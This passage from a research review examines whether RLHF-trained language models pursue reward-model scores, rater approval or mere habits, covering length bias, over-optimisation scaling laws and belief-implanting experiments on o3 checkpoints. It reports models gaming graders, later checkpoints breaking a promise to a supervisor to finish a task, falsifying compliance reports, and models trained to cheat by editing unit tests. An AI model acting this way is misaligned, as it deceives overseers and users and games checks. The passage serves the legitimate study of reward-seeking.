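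The head start may be smaller than it looks. Carlsmith notes that a capable model needs detailed concepts of human values, reward and the like whatever it cares about. One goal can then be simpler than another only in how easily the model's motivations can point to the relevant concept. A strategy that starts out rare isn't necessarily at a serious disadvantage either. In the replicator equation, a strategy that begins at one attempt in 10,000 takes only about twice as long to reach half of all attempts as one that begins at one in 100. But training has to sample the strategy before it can reinforce it. At one in 10,000, the strategy would appear about three times in a single pass through InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts.

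### When the grader changes

The example so far has used one fixed reward model, but developers often retrain the reward model on comparisons of the updated policy's answers, a cycle called iterated RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial policy's answers mostly deserve low scores, so a reward model trained only on those answers can become miscalibrated as the policy improves.

Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The gap between the small models' scores and the simulated raters' narrowed with each round, although the improvement levelled off after three. If retraining cut the disagreements from 4 prompts in 100 to 2, a policy that pleased the raters would lose only 0.04 points per episode. Retraining would not remove the loss entirely,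 because some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every version they tried.

Retraining the reward model also replaces old quirks with new ones, so by Carlsmith's argument against fixed targets, a general concept such as "whatever scores this answer" might do better as a target than the first network. Retraining doesn't make this concept easy to learn, though, because nothing in the prompts reveals that the network has changed. Wolf and colleagues also got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from its original state each round. A policy restarted this way trains against only one reward model, so training can't select for a concept that covers several.

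Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing training from the previous round's policy. Policies that had over-optimised struggled to recover, even with a better reward model. This looks more like entrenched habit than tracking the current score. But the evidence is weak, because the policy had only 410 million parameters and probably had no useful concept of a reward model, and they attribute part of the problem to a loss of variety in its answers.

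Training with a mix of graders is more likely to teach a policy the general concept of "whatever grades this answer", because the task often indicates which grader is in use. A coding problem may come with unit tests and a research task with a rubric, while an everyday question usually goes to a reward model. A policy that considers what will score its answer can adapt to each grader. Considering what raters would think is less useful for passing a unit test, and valuing one reward model's judgment doesn't help at all. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on tracking the grader, because this works across many environments. Grader-following trended upward over the training run they studied.

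The general concept doesn't always favour the reward model over the raters, since the grader is sometimes a person. *Physics of RL*, in its replies to comments, deliberately leaves open whether the model thinks about what the grader wants or about what will update its weights. The argument from variety therefore supports some representation of grading, but it favours the reward model only on tasks where the reward model is the grader.

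### Targets close to the score

Mallen's post gives two reasons to find reward-seeking in general plausible. First, it is a single goal that applies in every context, so training can reinforce it in all of them. Second, it requires no unnecessary reasoning. A model that earns reward only to gain power later needs an extra mechanism to check whether reward still serves that purpose, and that mechanism may gradually weaken if it isn't used during training.

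Both reasons also support the raters' approval as the target, because it is a simple goal with no further purpose behind it. But in the example, a policy that aims at it earns 0.08 points less per episode than one that aims at the reward model's judgment. Mallen expects the motivations that survive training to earn close to the maximum reward, but admits it's hard to know how close. A policy that values the raters' approval might earn enough to survive.

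Mallen counts a model as a reward-seeker whether it seeks "the score the reward-model would assign" or good performance "according to the training criteria". These goals can differ, because a model might take the training criteria to be the instructions that developers gave to raters, and follow those instead of the reward model's quirks.

A policy that values influence over the deployed model also has a reason to care about human opinion, because people help decide which model to deploy, and their opinion affects that decision without passing through the reward model. A policy that wanted to be deployed might not exploit a quirk in the reward model that raised its score if it expected human evaluators to dislike the result. Mallen also describes an AI that wants, above all, for everything to look good to its developers, and considers this a highly natural motivation. Such an AI would value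 human opinion, but the developers' rather than the raters'.

Developers select between models much less often than training selects by score. Choosing the best of ten candidate models provides at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, whereas a training run may score tens of thousands of answers. But if developers notice an unpleasant quirk, they can reject the model outright or fix its reward model. Mallen thinks it is far from certain that any of these motivations will arise, because a mix of more specific drives could earn just as much reward.

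### Code and conversation

The case for the grader as the target is strongest on tasks where the policy encounters many different grading flaws and can predict them from how the grading works. Coding is often such a task. A policy that has learned that the tests check only a few inputs can predict that code written for just those inputs will pass, even on a new problem. The same understanding earns reward on many problems, whereas separate habits would take longer to learn. No rater scores this work, however, so it gives the policy a reason to put the grader ahead of the developer's intentions, but not to put a reward model ahead of its raters.

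In ordinary conversation, the case for the raters as the target is stronger. Knowing what people like predicts most of the reward model's scores, and many of the remaining quirks are too idiosyncratic to predict. A policy could value the raters' approval, pick up a few habits from the reward model, and lose almost no reward. This depends on how often the score and the raters disagree, and the figure of 4 prompts in 100 may be too low. When Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in jargon or vagueness, reward models disagreed with most people more than half the time. If training involves many conflicts like these, a policy that aims to please raters loses more reward, although quirks that recur often are also the easiest to learn as habits.

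Developers usually train a single policy on both kinds of task. It could learn to think about graders while writing code and then do the same in conversation, where the grader is a reward model. *Physics of RL* suggests measuring this transfer by training small models in some environments and checking whether they also reason about the grader in others.

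## What do length bias and over-optimisation show?

Researchers noticed early that answers tend to get longer during RLHF, and mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. Their study is three years old and used small models, but it still clearly shows a policy adopting a reward model's preference.

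### Separating length from quality

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model was told to write better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

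To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training had improved the answers in other ways, a 110-token answer from the trained policy should outscore one from the original. They averaged these within-band gains, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain. On WebGPT the total gain was 0.82 points and the within-band gain was 0.02, so about 2% of the improvement came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the original answers were already close to the length limit.

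The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because the two sets of WebGPT answers hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the trained policy's answers closer to their original length, the figure rose to 15%, but length was still the main factor.

They then threw away the reward model and trained policies on a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

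Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly 156 tokens earns 1 point, and the reward falls as the answer gets longer or shorter than that. Language models simulating human raters then compared each trained policy with the original one:

| Training data | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight original answers |
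|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons won against the original policy, so 50% means no improvement. A reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the gain.

The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy did much worse than training on length, even though the picked answers were longer. Training on length must have changed something besides the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy reach the target length with more descriptive text, because repetitive padding would stray far from what the frozen copy writes. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

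### From a mild preference to a strong one

In the WebGPT comparisons, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same question, a reward model trained on these comparisons gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy examples. The reward model barely learned most of the comparisons, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. The policy then learned from scores that exaggerated the raters' preference for length.

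They also tested whether changing the reward model would change the policy. On Stack, they dropped comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then fitted a new reward model. The correlation between reward and answer length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained against the new model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the simulated raters preferred it to the standard trained policy 57% of the time. This is decent causal evidence that the reward model determines whether answers get longer or shorter.

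Balancing didn't work on every dataset. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed. Changes to the policy's training, such as a stronger KL penalty or a deduction for long answers, usually reduced the growth in length but never reversed it.

### Rebuilding a reward model from readable features

Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, while Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained for up to 5,000, using reward formulas built from human-readable features. Kim and Seo judged the results with a much larger reward model, which they treated as the true measure of quality. Their simplest formula gave one point for every hundred words. Under it, the larger model's score rose for about the first 1,000 steps and then fell steadily, while the word count kept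 climbing. A 400-step run would have ended before the decline. On one set of test prompts, the trained policy's answers averaged 351 tokens, up from 126, and were far more repetitive.

Kim and Seo then added features to find out what would keep quality rising. They multiplied the length score by the share of three-word sequences in the answer that were distinct, which penalises repetition. They also multiplied it by the answer's relevance to the question, as measured by a text-search network. For questions with a definite answer, they rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead of length. With all these changes, the large model's score rose throughout training on both datasets.

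On AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, the original policy won 15.9% of its comparisons, the policy trained on the full formula won 23.4%, and a policy trained on the large reward model won 29.1%. So a handful of readable features produced a little over half of the gain. The large reward model was trained on the judgments of other AI systems, so these results provide little direct evidence about human raters. But they suggest that much of what a policy learns from a reward model could be fairly simple.

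### What current reward models favour

Developers have worked on length bias since 2023, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public leaderboard. They prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded as when it is not.

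| Reward model | Chooses the short correct answer | Chooses the padded correct answer | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

In this comparison, the older model doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and favours padding. The newer models have the opposite bias, and Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the old bias from the training data overcorrected. The reversal is specific to this comparison. On a general benchmark, the newer models' scores still correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, though the longer answers there may well have contained more useful content.

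The other biases were as follows:

- **Overconfidence.** Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. When they did this to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. One of the strongest, the Skywork model built on Llama, chose a hedged correct answer over a blunt wrong one only 26.5% of the time on mathematics questions.
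- **Sycophancy.** They took questions that a reward model could already get right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the user's wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Model-specific style.** Scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of one particular language model's writing. The average strength was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.
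- **Answer order.** Moving the correct option between positions A and D changed accuracy in every reward model, by amounts ranging from trivial to very large. When the question listed the options in a sentence, the older model favoured the last one and the newer models mostly favoured the first.

Their correction works on a trained reward model without retraining it. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues average these lists over the padded answers and over the short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, along which padded and short answers differ. They then remove each answer's component along that direction before the last layer computes the score:

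$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The length correction narrowed the length gap in all five reward models, although the change in the Skywork model built on Llama was too small to be statistically reliable. The same method brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero and reduced the effect of answer order in some models. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers, their scores depended less on length, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

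Sycophancy was difficult to correct, because removing the direction for agreeing with the user also made reward models less likely to favour agreement when the user was right. Fein and colleagues think such biases are hard to separate from real signs of quality, and they warn that removing one bias at a time may just shift optimisation pressure to another.

They did not train policies against these reward models, so we don't know how much of each bias a policy would pick up. They also measured bias as departure from the correct answer. Raters may share some of these biases, such as the preference for confident answers, and a shared bias can't show whether a policy seeks the raters' approval or the reward model's.

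### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and models judge pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Averaged over all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Targeted retraining with extra comparisons lowered the average to 32.5%, which removed only about a sixth of the disagreement.

A reward model can also disagree with the choices it learned from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined an open reward model on about 160,000 comparisons from its training data and found that it scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of them. They also had GPT-4 judge which answers were helpful and harmless. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times.

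Two separately trained networks thus gave similar results, which contradicted the choice of the person who made the comparison. The networks might share a bias, but Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noisy labels. People misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button. Where that happened, the reward model may be closer than the recorded choices to what the raters would think on reflection. A policy that followed the reward model in such a case would contradict the label but still match the raters' considered opinion.

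### The over-optimisation curve

During training, a policy can exploit many features at once, including length. Measuring the overall effect would require human judgments of thousands of answers at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model. They used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its score as the true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

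They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger $n$ means more optimisation, and it moves the kept answers further from what the policy would typically write. The size of this shift has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

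Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it back down. To see the shape, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, which are invented values:

| Distance $d$ | Answers sampled per prompt, $n$ | Gold score $R(d)$ |
|---|---|---|
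| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$, while the proxy's score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

A slightly different formula fitted better for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$. It also rises and falls, but more gradually. Quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

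Two effects combine to produce the shape. The first is that a proxy is partly noise. If its score were true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, only half of every point gained on the proxy would be real. This makes the real gains smaller than the proxy's, but with well-behaved noise it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the second effect: optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, they suggest that if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

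Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping, since it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the quality reached at a given distance. This finding could depend on the training settings used.

The main limitation is the gold model. It is also a network, so it may miss the same things the proxies miss, and the experiment leaves out the ways people's choices fail to reflect what they really want.

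### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that train the policy directly on comparisons. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well too, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length was only one of the features these policies over-used. Policies with less capacity, because they were smaller or had a tighter limit on divergence, relied more on length.

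Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model during training. If a policy covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score should be $b\,d\ln k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,bd$. The prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, but it fits later simulations by Wolf and colleagues, in which the benefit levelled off after three rounds.

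How the curve depends on the amount of human data is less clear. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes the curve's rise and decline as established but still treats this dependence as an open question.

### Habits predict the same curves

Together these studies make a good case that a policy's behaviour follows its reward model where that model disagrees with its raters, though none of them shows this alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people but trained no policies. Gao and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues, and Kim and Seo all trained policies, but used networks instead of people to judge the results. It is still very likely that policies learn their reward models' departures from the raters, since training has access to the raters only through the reward model.

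The curves aren't evidence that the policy represents the score or values it, because they also appear with best-of-n sampling, which never changes the policy's weights. The policy writes its $n$ answers as it would have anyway, and a separate program chooses among them. Whatever the policy values is therefore the same at $n = 1$ and $n = 60{,}000$, yet the chosen answers still follow the proxy past the point where quality peaks.

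Reinforcement learning changes the policy, but a change in one habit is enough to produce the curve. Suppose a reward model gives one point for every extra hundred words, and the real benefit of $x$ hundred extra words is $x - 0.25x^2$. Each update makes the policy slightly more likely to keep writing. At 200 extra words, quality has risen by 1 point. At 400, it is back where it started, while the score has risen from 0 to 4. This can happen without the policy representing that a reward model exists. Kim and Seo's experiment with word counts closely resembled this example. The prompts gave the policy no information that a program was counting its words, and the reward was not based on the preferences of a rater or a network, yet quality rose and fell in the same way.

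The direct methods point the same way, because their policies declined without any separate reward model whose score they could have learned to chase.

Some details fit habits slightly better than deliberate exploitation. If policies were looking for weaknesses in the proxy to exploit, we might expect a more capable policy to find more of them. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. But they tested only two sizes, both GPT-3 models from before 2022. They also thought these models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Current models are far more capable, so we can infer little about them from this result.

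The curves do count against the hypothesis that the policy values the raters' approval, knows what they like, and acts on this throughout. Such a policy would stop lengthening its answers at 200 extra words, and quality would level off at the peak. If quality falls instead, either the policy doesn't value the raters' approval, or it is wrong about what they like, or training has built up habits that override the value. The second possibility is serious because, in the experiments with a gold model, the "raters" were a network, and the policy had no way to know which answers that network scored highly.

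### An observation that would separate them

Training rewarded longer answers, so every explanation above predicts them. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter needs to change what the policy believes about the reward model without changing what training has reinforced.

The reversal that Fein and colleagues found suggests a way to do this with length. Researchers could train a policy against an older reward model that favours padding, until the policy writes long solutions to mathematics problems, and then make two copies. They would train one copy on documents saying that developers have replaced the reward model with one that gives padded solutions lower scores, and that raters still like the extra detail. They would train the other copy on similar documents about something irrelevant. They would then ask both copies for solutions, with no further reinforcement learning.

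As in the bulleted-list example, a policy that values the current reward model's score should stop writing long solutions at once. A policy that writes them out of habit should continue, and so should one that values the raters' approval, because it has learned that their taste hasn't changed.

Using a feature that training never rewarded, such as the cited year in the bread example, would exclude the effect of the old habit. Using length instead has the advantage of pitting the belief against the habit, which gives some idea of their relative strength. Suppose the untaught copy averages 230 tokens per solution, and the documents say that the new reward model scores 100-token solutions highest. If the taught copy's average drops to 190, its belief about the reward model is affecting what it writes, but it has moved less than a third of the way to 100. Habit could explain the remaining gap,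 or the policy may only half believe the documents, so the experimenter would also have to measure how firmly it holds the new belief.

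## Do models follow what they believe the grader rewards?

In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported changing what several models believed about their graders, without further reinforcement learning. The models included unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3. After learning that a grader favoured a certain coding style, these models often adopted it, even when they had also learned that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. This tendency grew during o3's training.

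### Implanting a belief

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating new beliefs in the prompt, though that is the simplest way to give them to a model. The claims they needed were false and often odd, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about which kind of loop to write, so a model might not believe them. A capable model might also suspect that a conflict stated in the prompt was a test, as some models did.

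They used synthetic document finetuning instead. They first described a world in which the claim is true. A language model extracted individual facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 invented documents, including blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, just as it was originally trained on ordinary text. The later test prompts don't mention the grader's taste, so the model has to rely on what it learned.

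In one document, the script of a training video, an engineer reviewing a colleague's Python code says that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. He says code that uses them passes quality checks 96% of the time, compared with about 81% for code in general. None of the documents shows an AI system acting on such preferences.

In early experiments, models answered direct questions about the implanted facts correctly but often ignored those facts when writing code. Højmark and colleagues therefore removed the tag that normally starts each document and the ordinary text normally mixed in with the documents. Earlier researchers had added both to stop models from bringing up implanted facts in unrelated conversations. Without them, models recalled the facts more readily, though still not reliably in every task.

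### Why one belief is ambiguous

If a model writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may have inferred that users like them too, which would be belief transfer, as with the cited year. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, mentions that the documents may instead have just made comprehensions more salient to the model.

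In the first version of their experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one known party, then used documents to teach each model the preference of a single party. Because of belief transfer, behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please.

Their solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary for-loops, while the other learns that the grader prefers for-loops and users prefer comprehensions. The measure is the difference between the copies:

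$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the rival party. $R$ is the share of answers that have feature $f$, so a positive gap means the model followed the grader rather than the rival.

Raw percentages make it hard to compare features. If a model already uses double quotes 95% of the time, no belief can raise the rate by more than 5 points. For most of their comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting:

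$$\text{log-odds gap} = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the previous formula, in the same order. On this scale, going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. A rate of 0% or 100% would give an infinite value, so they add two imaginary answers to every count, one with the feature and one without.

An invented example shows what the second belief contributes. Take two models that both write comprehensions 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Reading documents about comprehensions adds 0.5, whatever the documents claim. The first model cares mostly about the grader, whose preference moves its log-odds by 1, while the users' preference moves them by 0.25. The other cares only about users, whose preference moves its log-odds by 1.25. If the influences simply add up, the models write comprehensions at these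 rates:

| What the documents teach | Model that cares mostly about the grader | Model that cares only about users |
|---|---|---|
| Grader likes comprehensions (model infers that users do too) | 94% | 94% |
| Grader likes comprehensions, users like for-loops | 90% | 56% |
| Grader likes for-loops, users like comprehensions | 68% | 94% |

The two models look identical with one belief but differ with opposed beliefs, where the log-odds gap is +1.5 for the model that cares mostly about the grader and −2.5 for the one that cares only about users.

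The original 73% and the added 0.5 cancel out in both gaps because they are the same in both copies. This is the main advantage over the evidence from length bias and over-optimisation, which habits could explain. Both copies went through the same reinforcement learning, so a habit of writing comprehensions would raise the rate in both and leave the gap at zero. However, the gap is only relative, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it cares about them equally.

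### The parties and the tasks

The grader in the documents is an automated program that OpenAI uses to score code during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues set it against three alternatives. The first was the worldwide community of developers who use language models to write code, which represented the user. The second was OpenAI's leadership, which had supposedly made the style company policy. The third was European Union law, in the form of an invented Digital Code Clarity Act. They expected EU law to matter little to a model writing code, so it served as a control.

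The researchers chose three matters of style on which neither option is more correct: comprehensions or for-loops, double or single quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors and continue or stop at once. The four parties form six pairs, so with three styles and two directions of disagreement, each model needed 36 separately trained copies. Each party had the same number of documents, with almost the same total length, so that none had an advantage from volume.

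Højmark and colleagues mainly studied four checkpoints of o3, saved at even intervals during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested these checkpoints on 14 coding evaluations. Four covered short Python problems, longer programming exercises, coding tasks tied to an ethical dilemma, and tasks in which the model has to make a promise. The other ten placed a little coding inside a scenario about alignment, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, and were scored only on the style of the code. They added these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about what was being graded, so the average over all 14 gives a lot of weight to situations where they expected a stronger effect.

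### Testing the method on models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose target they had chosen, because nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please. They put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in workspaces where documents described different parties' conflicting wishes, and told it to favour one party. They kept the attempts in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own aim. Training on the results produced one model that pleased the grader, one that pleased users and one that pleased OpenAI's leadership.

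On the short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models aimed to please. For example, when the grader's taste conflicted with the users', the grader-pleasing model showed a gap of 81 percentage points on comprehensions. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected result on the other three main evaluations.

The user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users on those three evaluations. Højmark and colleagues think the cause is this model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and it had learned to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, which interfered with the new training. The training also had a weaker effect on this model. When asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two models named their targets 94% and 99% of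 the time. Still, its preference had shifted towards users on all four evaluations compared with the original model.

This explanation is plausible, but if a model trained to please people can come out as slightly favouring the grader, a single small positive gap in another model is weak evidence that it cares more about the grader than about people. A change in the gap during training is better evidence, because a lopsided set of documents should affect early and late checkpoints similarly.

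### The trend over o3's training

Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap grew from the earliest checkpoint of o3's training to the latest, whether measured against users, leadership or EU law. Højmark and colleagues estimate the probability of an increase at practically 100% in each case. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, stayed comparatively flat, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to every preference it read about.

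Individual evaluations varied more. The rise was clearest on the short Python problems and the promise tasks. Across the ten added evaluations and three rivals, the probability of an increase was above 95% in 20 of the 30 comparisons. But on the ethical-dilemma tasks, the grader's advantage over users more likely fell than rose. These probabilities account only for randomness in the models' answers, so another training run might not show the same trend.

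The gap might also have grown just because later checkpoints recalled the documents more often. In the longest fifth of the reasoning traces from the ten added evaluations, the share mentioning an implanted preference did rise, from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap using only answers in which the model recalled a preference correctly and didn't mix any up. The average gap still rose against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, this filter left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each added evaluation, and only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations had usable answers from both checkpoints.

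A harder problem is that when o3 mentioned an implanted preference during the main evaluations, it was almost always the grader's. Training on opposed beliefs removes the effect of belief transfer only if the model takes the rival's preference into account. If it recalls that graders like single quotes but not that users prefer double quotes, it could still assume that users like single quotes too. When asked directly, the checkpoints correctly stated the rivals' preferences, and a belief can affect behaviour without appearing in the reasoning. But we can't be sure that they weighed the two parties' preferences against each other whenever they wrote code.

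Højmark and colleagues argue that selective recall may itself reflect what a model cares about. Their leadership-pleasing model recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time after learning that leadership wanted the opposite. A model trained the same way, but without the documents about leadership, recalled EU law's preference every time. The leadership-pleasing model sometimes remembered both preferences, considered what leadership would want, and gave leadership's preference when asked about EU law. So o3 may neglect users' wishes because it cares more about the grader. That would still be a form of reward-seeking, though different from knowingly overruling the user.

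Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, but this did not reproduce the trend. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but its advantage did not consistently grow from the early to the late checkpoint. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 to 69 points, while its advantage over leadership went from 50 to 48. When they appeared in the higher-priority instructions that developers write, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

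They trust the documents more than the prompts, partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise with training, but that expectation isn't evidence that it rose. Their better argument is that the prompt results were unstable. In GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour became −9 and −5 after they added one line labelling the task a "subtle bug". The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goals.

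### Breaking a promise

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment about honesty. One copy of each model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model needs a certain file-editing tool to finish its coding task, but its supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if it promises never to use that tool. They recorded how often the model made the promise and then broke it:

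| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are 1.90 at 87% and −2.31 at 9%, a difference of 4.2. For the early one, they are −0.41 at 40% and −1.15 at 24%. Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. Each rate comes from roughly 300 attempts, so the early gap of 16 points has a margin of error of about 7 points. The early gap is probably real, but it is much smaller than the late one.

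The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Most of the effect came from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. Comparing two copies is meant to cancel this kind of side effect.

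The same pattern appeared when a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The gap between the two beliefs was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one. These results matter more than those on coding style because they concern behaviour that developers care about. But they are narrower, since they cover only two checkpoints and set the grader only against leadership. The documents also described situations similar to the promise test, so the model had to generalise less than in the coding-style experiments.

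### Models trained to cheat

The o3 trend comes from comparing checkpoints of one run, and many things change during a run. A more controlled comparison uses two models that Redwood Research had trained for a different project, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood rewarded them for code that passed unit tests and didn't check how they got there. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave the cheating models and the originals the same documents and compared their gaps on the short Python problems, using comprehensions as the feature:

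| Model | Mean gap, original | Mean gap, after training to cheat | Gap against users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points | 29 to 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points | 0 to 7 points |

The means are over all three rivals. The other two styles gave similar results on these problems.

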